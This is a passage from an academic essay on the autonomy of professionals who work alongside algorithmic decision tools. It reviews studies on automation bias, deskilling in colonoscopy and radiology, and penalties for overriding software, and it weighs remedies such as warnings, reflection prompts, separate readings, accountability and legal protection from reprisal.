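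The fourth premise is the weakest, partly because "authority" has two meanings. Someone may be an authority because they are likely to be right or because they are entitled to decide. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist treats the cardiologist as the better judge of heart problems, but still feels entitled to make the referral. The radiologist who believes the software is "more authoritative" may mean only that it is more often right. The argument works only if the radiologist also believes that it is not their place to disagree.

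People also defer for reasons unrelated to self-regard. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk scores to protect themselves may have been quite sure of their own judgment. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells also pose a problem for the premise. They mostly resisted advice that contradicted them, and a general lack of self-regard would be an odd explanation for such selective deference.

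A single act of deference reveals little about whether operators see themselves as entitled to decide. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 operators do not, and that 80 percent of those 30 follow the software when the evidence conflicts with it. Suppose also that 40 percent of the other 70 follow it, for reasons such as haste, fear or a considered policy. Then 24 operators from the first group and 28 from the second defer. Someone who sees an operator defer should raise the probability that the operator belongs to the first group from 30 percent to about 46 percent.

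Jovchevski and colleagues conclude with the weaker claim that deference "may indicate" a workplace that erodes operators' self-regard. This claim is easier to defend, and employers could investigate it. They could ask operators in advance whether they feel entitled to override the system, or remove the penalties for overriding it and see whether the deference continues. They could also compare how operators treat the software with how they treat a human second reader with the same track record. An operator who readily contradicts the human but never the software is probably responding to something other than accuracy.

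### The overconfident operator

An operator can also have high self-regard and decide badly. Suppose a doctor overrides most alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, although the alerts are usually correct. The doctor feels fully entitled to decide and will defend each override at length. If autonomy required only reflection and a belief in one's own authority, this doctor could count as highly autonomous.

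Garnett accepts something close to this result. He thinks some forms of arrogance add to people's autonomy by making them harder to control, although this is not an attractive way to be autonomous. Carolyn McLeod would disagree. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, autonomy requires justified self-trust, which people lack if they overestimate or underestimate their competence. Her account suits operators well in one respect, because it treats unfounded confidence and unfounded deference as the same kind of fault. It also allows a radiologist to remain autonomous when they defer to software because they have correctly judged it to be better.

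Tying autonomy to justified self-trust has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose the doctor's overrides are right 70 percent of the time at one hospital, but only 40 percent of the time at another with different patients. When the doctor moves from the first to the second, their self-trust stops being justified and they become less autonomous, although nothing in their mind has changed. Westlund offers a more plausible diagnosis, that excessive confidence can undermine autonomy by leaving a person without the humility that answerability requires. On this view, the doctor would not become less autonomous just by moving, but would if they saw the new figures and refused to consider that they might be wrong.

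### How much a procedural theorist can absorb

A procedural theorist might say that appealing to competence adds nothing new, because the capacity condition already covers it. Jovchevski and colleagues, for example, treat responding to repeated errors as part of the capacity to revise beliefs. The capacity condition can also include self-trust. Trudy Govier argues that people cannot rely on their own critical reflection without a basic sense of competence and worth, which makes self-trust a requirement of reflecting well.

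Procedural accounts have more difficulty accommodating skill at the job itself. Suppose a trainee working alone knows that they cannot read the scans and, after careful thought, decides to follow the software's labels. The trainee has autonomously chosen to rely on the software, but has made no judgment of their own about any nodule. A procedural theorist who wants to require such judgments can add skill at reading scans to the capacity condition. The condition would then vary from job to job and demand much more than minimal rationality. But it would still be neutral about content, because it would not require a skilled reader to reach any particular conclusion.

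Procedural accounts cannot absorb standing at all. The caseworker whose manager forbids any change to the system's refusals may reflect perfectly and conclude that a refusal is wrong. The manager has not interfered with that reflection, so the procedural independence condition, which protects reflection from interference, is met. The natural procedural verdict is therefore that the caseworker is autonomous but unfree. For Oshana, lacking the power to change the refusal counts against the caseworker's autonomy too.

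### Part of autonomy or a cause of it

On a causal view, good conditions help people become and remain autonomous. On a constitutive view, some of those conditions are part of what autonomy is. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold the causal view of material, legal and informational resources. They compare these resources to oxygen, which people need to be autonomous, though breathing it is not an aspect of autonomy.

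Whether feedback is part of autonomy or only a cause of it affects how an employer would check whether operators are autonomous. Suppose two caseworkers are equally skilled and confident and reflect equally well, but only one is told by their office how earlier cases turned out. If feedback is part of autonomy, the caseworker without it is less autonomous by definition, and an inspector could establish this without meeting either of them. If feedback is only a cause, the inspector must find out whether its absence has harmed that caseworker's judgment.

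The two views also lead to different remedies. On the constitutive view, an office improves its caseworkers' autonomy as soon as it starts sending out reports, even if nobody opens them. On the causal view, the reports improve autonomy only if they change how people think, and the office could use another measure instead, such as regular case discussions. The causal view is more useful here because under it the employer has to check that a measure works.

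Recognised authority is harder to classify. Laitinen and Sahlgren list legal resources among the preconditions of autonomy, but they also describe legal recognition as the most important institutional form of respect, and they count respect from others as part of autonomy itself. A hospital rule that the radiologist's reading prevails over the software's could therefore be either a precondition of the radiologist's autonomy or part of it.

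Khader thinks constitutive views are politically dangerous. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, then people in bad conditions are less autonomous by definition. They also lose the main argument against letting others decide for them, which is that doing so would violate their autonomy. The same might happen to operators in an understaffed benefits office, where caseworkers have no time, no feedback and no support when they disagree with the software's score. A manager could use the office's own neglect to justify taking away their authority, by arguing that they are not autonomous anyway and the software may as well decide.

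Oshana replies that social conditions, not philosophers' concepts, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers have some choice about which concept to adopt and should consider how others will use it. In defence, Mackenzie argues that a person can lack opportunities without losing any self-governance. Khader thinks this distinction helps only if Mackenzie can also explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict.

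Laitinen and Sahlgren have a better answer to the manager. They base the right to respect on people's capacities, including those that others have hindered. If hindered capacities didn't count, nobody could object on grounds of autonomy to treatment that stops people from becoming autonomous. By this reasoning, caseworkers who lack time keep their standing and have a claim against the office. The office may still have to take some decisions away from them for the claimants' sake, because Khader's argument concerns authority over one's own life and caseworkers decide about other people.

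Khader also warns against turning autonomy under good conditions into an ideal of character for people living under bad ones. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color, whose career depends on expensive grooming and constant agreeableness. If Lydia acts as though nobody expects these things of her, her career will suffer. Likewise, a theory on which caseworkers should act as independent authorities, even in an office that punishes overrides, places the burden of reform on the people least able to bring it about.

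A causal view avoids these problems, and Khader finds it highly plausible that good conditions enable people to reflect and to do what they want. She asks what anyone gains by calling opportunities "autonomy" when a lack of opportunity is already plainly bad. Applying the term to time, feedback and information seems to add very little. Some operators judge well with less of them than others need.

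An operator's autonomy in a decision has to include at least the standing to change the outcome, because without that power the operator has not made the decision at all. A caseworker who has the power but little time may decide hurriedly, but the decision is still the caseworker's. If the caseworker has unlimited time but cannot change a refusal, they can only form an opinion about it.

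## How skill, self-trust and freedom to disagree are lost

An employer can discourage disagreement with a system without forbidding it. Suppose a benefits office lets caseworkers change any refusal the software proposes, but requires a written justification for each change. Each justification takes ten minutes to write, while accepting a refusal takes one click. A caseworker who disagrees with 8 of the day's 40 refusals must find an extra 80 minutes or let some of them stand.

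### The price of disagreement

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that rules like this make the system's output the default, so operators have to defend their own judgment against it. Even operators with good reasons to disagree may become less willing to, because each disagreement means extra work and may count against them in an audit or performance review.

A simple model shows how accepting the software's decision can become the default. Suppose a caseworker values a correct decision at v and a wrong one at zero, and overriding the software takes time and trouble that they value at c. If p is the probability that the software is wrong about a claim, overriding is worth pv − c and accepting is worth (1 − p)v, so overriding is better only if p is greater than 1/2 + c/(2v). If c is zero, the caseworker overrides whenever the software is probably wrong. If c is 60 percent of v, they override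 only when they are more than 80 percent sure that it is wrong, and they let other refusals stand even when they think each one is more likely wrong than right. The log then shows few overrides, which a manager may take as proof that the software is accurate.

Doctors risk much more by disagreeing with NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. Buijsman and colleagues, who take the case from the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi, explain that it screens a patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who learns that the drugs were for the patient's dog has a defeater, a reason to doubt the estimate, because the system did not process that fact. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can be labelled "overprescribers", which puts their medical licence at risk and may even lead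 to prosecution.

There is a case for monitoring how doctors prescribe opioids, since careless prescribing can kill patients. But doctors are labelled as overprescribing for the deviation itself, whatever their reason for it. The label also doesn't cover the opposite mistake of wrongly leaving a patient in pain.

The surveyed Canadian judges and lawyers faced a similar imbalance. They preferred to use risk tools they doubted because it was safer for them. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits another crime, the score is on file as a warning the judge ignored, but if the judge detains a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out that the detention was unnecessary. The survey recorded only their preferences, so it does not show how many rulings the scores changed.

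Judges can also use risk scores to justify decisions they have other reasons to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive sanctions. They were under pressure to process heavy caseloads, protect the public and withstand public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score only when it supports detention has not deferred to it, although the written ruling may read as if they had.

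In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges ignored a new sentencing tool. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials there, who called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this more to how the courts were organised, including local norms about reports to judges, than to personal distrust of algorithms. How hard it is to disagree with a tool therefore depends on the institution as well as the software. The Polish advisors' managers, for example, discouraged them from changing job seekers' categories, and this pressure was not built into the software.

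For *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis interviewed 122 senior professionals in Italian organisations. They count templates for justifying overrides among the practices that preserve autonomy, because managers can use them to record why they resisted a suggestion. But everyone in the sample was an executive or a top manager. Someone at that level can probably disagree in writing at little risk, whereas a caseworker on a temporary contract may not want a file of such statements.

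Making it harder to disagree with a system could improve decisions if operators often override it for bad reasons. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges in the bail cases it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the model above, however, the added difficulty deters operators who are unsure and has little effect on those who are certain, so an overconfident judge will override anyway, while a careful judge with a moderately good reason to disagree will accept the recommendation.

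### Losing a skill

Operators who seldom disagree also get less practice at judging cases. The result is usually called deskilling, but the term covers two different things. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues use "deskilling" only when someone loses a skill they already had, and "upskilling inhibition" when a trainee never gets the chance to develop it. To show a loss, researchers have to test the same people before and after they use a system, but to show a failure to learn, they have to compare trainees who learned with and without the system.

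Very few studies have done either. The systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues covers 22 papers on medicine: six interview studies, thirteen reviews of various kinds, an essay and two opinion pieces. These papers show that doctors and researchers worry about deskilling, which is weak evidence that it happens. Some describe over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as a consequence. Both could be right, since a doctor who relies on the software too much may lose skill and then have to rely on it more.

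The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected polyps on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before to 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6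 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the rate fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else that changed when the AI arrived could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests workload. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the system arrived to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may miss more. A heavier workload could affect every doctor, so it could also explain why most of them got worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

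A newer trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

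| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. The part of this gain that remains in the last column almost disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few in the final phase, which raised the group's average. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed the same.

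The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they tested doctors under different conditions. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations during the same months, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, and point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has grown used to waiting for the AI's box to appear may search less actively on a day without it, but may recover the habit of searching within weeks. In that case "deskilling" would be a slightly misleading name for what happened in Poland, although patients examined on those days would still have had a less active search.

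The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. Its confidence interval is compatible with a lasting fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may have kept their skill because they paid little attention to it. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. Some of them also did few examinations at the end, in one case only 14, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, likewise found that detection without AI did not decline, but improvement over time could have hidden some harm there too.

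### Never learning it

The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned the basics without AI, unlike trainees who start with it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. This is the right comparison for the question, and the result goes against the usual fear that AI weakens skill. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have made much of the difference.

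When software draws a box around a polyp, it may teach a beginner what polyps look like, since the beginner can examine the marked spot immediately and check whether the software was right. Other kinds of help may teach less. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with an AI tool that prompted them to improve their comments. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The prompts had kept the quality up without teaching the students to do the same alone. As Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment did not look at long-term effects, so it is better evidence of dependence than of a lasting failure to learn.

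### Losing confidence

People can lose a skill, which Buijsman and colleagues call cognitive deskilling, and they can lose confidence in it, which they call metacognitive deskilling. They cite research in which doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose patients after relying on AI. They also cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. In another study, financial professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. These self-reports may themselves reflect lower confidence.

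Losing skill and losing self-trust lead to different mistakes. A radiologist who loses skill but stays confident will override correct labels, while one who keeps the skill but loses confidence will accept wrong labels that they could have caught. Testing the second radiologist's unaided reading would not reveal the loss of confidence. To detect both problems, an employer would have to ask operators how sure they are and compare their answers with their results.

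Jovchevski and colleagues think that deskilling and penalties for disagreeing with software reinforce each other. Operators who are penalized whenever they disagree will disagree less, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and defending a judgment. They then trust themselves less, and the next disagreement feels riskier. This is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it, since the doctors faced no known penalty for disagreeing with the software. To test it, researchers would have to follow operators for years in workplaces with different rules about overriding the software.

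### Learning the system's standards

An operator may keep their skill and confidence and still judge differently because of what they have absorbed from the system. Buijsman and colleagues report an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people classified medical images, some of them with the help of a biased AI. Those with the AI made more errors than those without it, and the errors matched its bias. When everyone then classified a second set of images without the AI, the people who had used it still made more errors. Among them, those who had trusted it more made more errors.

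In this experiment, participants kept making the faulty system's errors after it was removed. How long this effect lasts is unclear, because there was only one round without the AI. Buijsman and colleagues expect such biases to persist, arguing that people are especially open to influence when they are curious and unsure of an answer. A retest after some months could check this prediction about memory. An experienced radiologist with firm views might also absorb less of the bias than someone new to the task.

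Buijsman and colleagues treat the result as a threat to the authenticity of people's values. But the participants seem to have picked up a false belief about what the images showed, which is a failure of competence. A second experiment they cite comes closer to values. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against it. Both the posts and the opinions participants gave afterwards leaned towards the model's side. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 percent when it did not.

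The distinction between beliefs and values matters for operators because feedback can correct only beliefs. Suppose a radiologist thinks that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. They should then order the scan whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. But the software clears every nodule with less than a 10 percent chance of cancer, which implies that a missed cancer is only 9 times as bad. After some years, the radiologist may feel that a 7 percent chance is nothing to worry about. Their estimates of the chance could still be accurate, so biopsy results would not reveal the change. They have adopted the vendor's judgment of how bad a missed cancer is, and may not know that the vendor made one.

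This example is invented, and the experiments do not show that professionals' standards drift this way. If their standards do drift, the damage would be hard to undo. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can often regain a competence, sometimes just by working without the AI, but struggle to notice changes in their own values because the standards they would use to judge them may also have changed. Before introducing the software, a hospital could record how its radiologists weigh missed cancers against unnecessary scans. Radiologists who later found that they weighed these differently could then decide whether they had learned something or just got used to the software.

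### Which losses matter

Some skills are worth giving up for larger aims, and few people regret that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic. Buijsman and colleagues argue that deskilling is a problem when people have to monitor the quality of a system's decisions, or when they sometimes have to decide without the system.

In colonoscopy, AI can improve detection while doctors use it and weaken their detection when they work without it. How much the loss matters depends on how often they work without AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 points. If a hospital had that gain in examinations with AI and the Polish loss of 6 points in those without, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in at least 30 percent of examinations. This is only a rough guide, because the two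 figures come from different patients. If AI doesn't improve detection by experienced doctors, as in Norway, there is no gain to offset any loss.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, separates acceptable from objectionable deskilling by whether the skills lost are part of individual or collective autonomy. It lists the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making needs, and abilities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. On this view, letting a language model choose whom to date is objectionable in a way that using a robot vacuum cleaner is not.

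The proposal explains why losing the ability to spot a polyp differs from losing the ability to decide what risks a patient should run. It is less useful for deciding which professional skills to protect. Reading scans is not fundamental to most people's autonomy, but a hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes needs them to keep that skill. The paper also cites the risk that an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronic equipment. That is a reason to preserve any skill people would urgently need in a blackout, including many that have little to do with autonomy.

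### What each account detects

Losses of skill, self-trust and freedom to disagree look alike in a log of decisions, because each can make an operator follow the system. An employer should be able to tell them apart by removing the penalty for overriding the system, or by removing the system for a while. The table shows the result to expect in each case, and how each loss would count under the two accounts of autonomy.

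| Loss | After the penalty or system is removed | Procedural account | Substantive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to disagree | Operators soon act on their own judgment again | Less autonomous if the threat amounts to coercion, or if operators feel alienated from their motive for complying | Less autonomous, because they lack the standing to disagree |
| Skill | Mistakes continue until operators have practised | Still autonomous if they know their limits and can reflect on them | Less autonomous, because they lack competence |
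| Own standards | Operators go on judging as the system did | Less autonomous if they would reject the new standards on learning where they came from | Less autonomous if they can no longer apply the standards of their profession |

A doctor who refuses a prescription only for fear of being labelled an "overprescriber" can still judge the patient's needs and could tell a colleague exactly why the refusal is wrong. Unlike the radiologist who deferred to the label on a nodule, the doctor has not come to think that the system knows better. A procedural theorist who looked only at the doctor's reasoning would find nothing wrong with it. The problem is the threat to the doctor's licence, which is easier to identify on an account that asks whether operators can disagree without losing their livelihood.

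Under the substantive account, it is harder to identify a loss of autonomy in radiologists who have absorbed the software's threshold, because they may be skilled, respected and sure of their right to decide, and so meet most of its conditions. A historical version of the procedural account works better here because it makes autonomy depend on how they acquired the threshold and whether they would accept it if they knew how. But it could miss the problem in radiologists who trained with the software from the start, as it could with other deep conditioning.

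Pressure may eventually weaken private judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that incentives to comply can, over time, encourage uncritical thinking. A doctor who knows they will refuse the prescription anyway has little reason to ask about the dog. Removing the penalty after a few years of not asking might change very little.

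## What institutions can supply and whether it works

A caseworker can choose to think harder about a claim, but usually can't choose to have more time for it, feedback on how earlier claims turned out, or protection from punishment for disagreeing with the software. The employer, the vendor or the law has to provide these. Researchers have tested some of the measures that might help, with mixed results, while others are still supported only by argument.

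### Warnings that the system may be wrong

Radiologists know many of the ways an MRI scanner can fail. If a patient does not hold their breath for the whole scan, the radiologist notices and pauses it, because the images would be inaccurate. Buijsman and colleagues, who give this example, point out that AI systems rarely come with comparable signs of failure. A system's own confidence rating is a poor substitute, since a minimal change to an image can make the system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence.

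In *Spotting when algorithms are wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore propose designing workplaces so that operators receive defeaters when they need them. One example is an outlier warning, which alerts the operator when a new case is very different from the data the system learned from. AI systems tend to be less reliable on such cases. Another example is a flag that shows doctors using NarxCare, the opioid-risk system, which of a patient's prescriptions came from a veterinarian.

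Both examples are undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt the basis of a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues think that rebutting defeaters, which give evidence for a different conclusion, are better suited to countering automation bias. For instance, if a system diagnoses one condition from a scan, the screen could also show laboratory values that fit another better. The doctor would then have to weigh the evidence for each.

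Buijsman and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that empirical evidence for defeaters was still lacking. One possible difficulty is that a warning about unusual cases can flag many correct recommendations and still miss most mistakes. Suppose a lender's system gets 5 percent of ordinary applications wrong and 25 percent of unusual ones, and one application in ten is unusual. Among 1,000 applications, it makes 45 mistakes on ordinary ones and 25 on unusual ones. An outlier warning that flagged every unusual application and no others would appear 100 times, but the recommendation would be correct in 75 of those cases. It would also miss 45 of the 70 mistakes. Loan officers might learn to ignore the warning, or check applications without one less carefully.

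More warnings would help operators catch more mistakes, but Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many could overload operators or become a formality. An employer could instead change what the system displays. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the operator's analysis. A lender could show officers how an applicant's income and debts have changed without recommending refusal. The officers would then need more time for each file, which would reduce the time saved by using the software.

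### Questions and first judgments

A reflection machine is software that questions operators about a recommendation before they act on it. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for medicine, where the software might ask why the diagnostic system reached its conclusion, what else could explain the findings, and which facts about the patient the system may have overlooked. The radiologist who discharged the patient with the spiculated nodule might have had to state what on the scan counted against the "benign" label. On a procedural account, this is a direct way to support autonomy, because it prompts operators to reflect without telling them what to conclude.

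Operators might trust the questions too much, as they do recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this risk fairly small because a reflection machine asks questions and does not supply facts. But their examples include machines that highlight inconsistent data or unusual patients, and such highlights can be wrong. Even an accurate question can mislead by directing attention. A radiologist who has just answered three questions about smoking may look less carefully at the edges of the nodule.

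There is little evidence that reflection tools improve decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that these tools can strengthen people's critical capacities, but people who think more critically won't necessarily catch more wrong recommendations. The questions also take time, so they don't suit decisions that people must make within seconds. Operators may come to answer them mechanically, much as they click "approve". Jovchevski and colleagues propose unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to the substance of an answer, but they worry that an operator and a language model will adapt to each other over the years until the questions become superficial. Operators could also have another language model write their answers.

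A simpler measure is to have operators record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation. Some evidence suggests that the order matters. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23 percent lower when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when they did the writing themselves. Today's models write much better drafts, so the 23 percent figure is out of date, but people may still find it harder to question a finished draft than to write their own.

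However, a first judgment is not enough to protect an operator. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells had given their own answers two weeks before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned some correct ones. A judgment recorded a minute earlier might be harder to abandon, but people who have committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice. The main benefit of recording first judgments may be to supervisors, who could see when a recommendation changed someone's mind. They could learn this from a random sample of cases, without slowing down the rest.

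### Explanations and training

Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy for opaque systems. A typical explanation lists or highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. In the tests that Buijsman and colleagues review, popular techniques of this kind did little or nothing to help users reject wrong outputs, accept correct ones, or predict what the system would do with new cases. A 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

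One reason may be that an explanation makes a recommendation look well founded whether or not it is. An officer who reads that irregular income lowered an applicant's score learns what influenced the system, but not whether irregular income predicts default among gig workers, which the officer needs to know to judge the recommendation. Buijsman and colleagues allow that newer techniques may work better. Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers, but an operator cannot assume that these describe how the model reached the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

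The philosopher Sass has proposed training professionals and showing them how uncertain each output is. In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) welcome both measures but argue that these put too much of the burden on operators. They worry first about operators' attention. Drivers who monitor a self-driving car react more slowly as they come to trust it, because it so rarely needs them. A loan officer who waits all day for an uncertain case may likewise be slow to engage when one appears, however well they understand the display. Buijsman and colleagues also worry about incentives, because knowing how to question an output is of little use to someone whose employer rewards quick decisions and punishes slow ones.

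Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a system with high certainty about most cases could decide those alone and leave the rest to operators, who would then have enough meaningful work to avoid boredom and stay alert. This depends on the system's certainty being accurate, which remains difficult to achieve. It also removes people from many decisions, which a lender in Europe would have to justify under the GDPR.

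Training can also aim to preserve a skill. Pilots and doctors already have to refresh their skills regularly, and Buijsman and colleagues propose that people who work with AI should sometimes do the task without it. They knew of no results showing whether this works. Practising on real cases could harm the people concerned if the system would have done better, so an employer might instead use old cases with known outcomes. Such cases also allow immediate feedback, which operators seldom get in their daily work.

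### Separate readings

An institution can also have the operator and the system work separately, so that the operator doesn't have to correct the system's work. Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence, because many programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, seeing wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

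Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested a separate reading in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram without knowing the others' conclusions, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. This showed that the AI could replace the second radiologist without a meaningful loss of detection.

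Having two readers check each mammogram helps when they miss different cancers. If each finds 80 percent of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they find 96 percent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same ones, the second reader adds nothing. False alarms also add up, so if each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy women, together they could flag almost 10 percent. Swedish radiologists therefore discussed the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) found that cancer was more common among recalled women whose mammograms the AI had flagged than among those whose mammograms a radiologist had flagged.

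The first radiologist's judgment in this arrangement is clearly their own, and they go on practising the whole task. But when radiologists discuss the disputed cases, they may defer to the AI or dismiss it too easily if they know it flagged the mammogram. Separate readings therefore remove the problem of automation bias for undisputed cases but only postpone it for disputed ones.

Other studies mostly support the use of AI in screening, but not all of them tested separate readings. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, distinguishes among systems that read scans independently, systems that decide how many people read a scan, and systems that only mark the image. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,033 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists were needed. Screening with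 AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and required 44.3 percent fewer readings. This is good evidence that the AI is useful, but it does not show that the radiologists judged independently, because they worked with the AI's output.

Three more studies come closer to the arrangement in ScreenTrustCAD. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch-led study in which one human reader and an AI found more cancers than two human readers. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a study of the BreastScreen programme, found slightly fewer cancers when an AI replaced one radiologist, but the number of readings fell by 41.4 percent even with more disagreements to settle. ICT&Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes an evaluation for Britain's National Health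 Service in which using AI as a second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. The lower figure was for the first human reader alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the AI can replace a second human reader.

Separate readings save labor in breast screening only because the programmes previously used two people, whereas a loan application usually gets one officer. If a bank asked officers to assess each file without the score and sent every disagreement to a colleague, it would pay for the extra assessments as well as the software. It might do this only for large loans, or for applicants whose scores are known to be unreliable.

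### Accountability for accuracy

Accountability may lead people to check a system more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues report an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who had to answer only for tracking, another part of the task, or for nothing.

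Employers can less clearly achieve the same effect with professionals. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. But when Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, the change had no significant effect on their performance. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checks. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

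An employer who holds operators accountable for accuracy needs to check for both kinds of mistake. A bank that reviews only defaulted loans will find every wrong approval but no wrong refusals, so its officers have good reason to follow the software whenever it recommends refusal. The bank could have experienced lenders reassess a random sample of refusals, though this takes their time and cannot show for certain whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

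Accountability can also backfire. If officers have only four minutes for each file, reviewing their accuracy may lead them to follow the software to avoid blame.

### Protection from reprisal

The AI Act requires employers to give human overseers authority and support but does not expressly protect them from dismissal for using that authority. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 does protect overseers at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise work through apps. Article 10 requires these platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions effectively, and to ensure they have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The overseers must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

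The same article requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If a courier challenges a decision, Article 11 requires the platform to reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Staff who review a challenge and find that the software was wrong can therefore cite a legal duty as well as their right to disagree.

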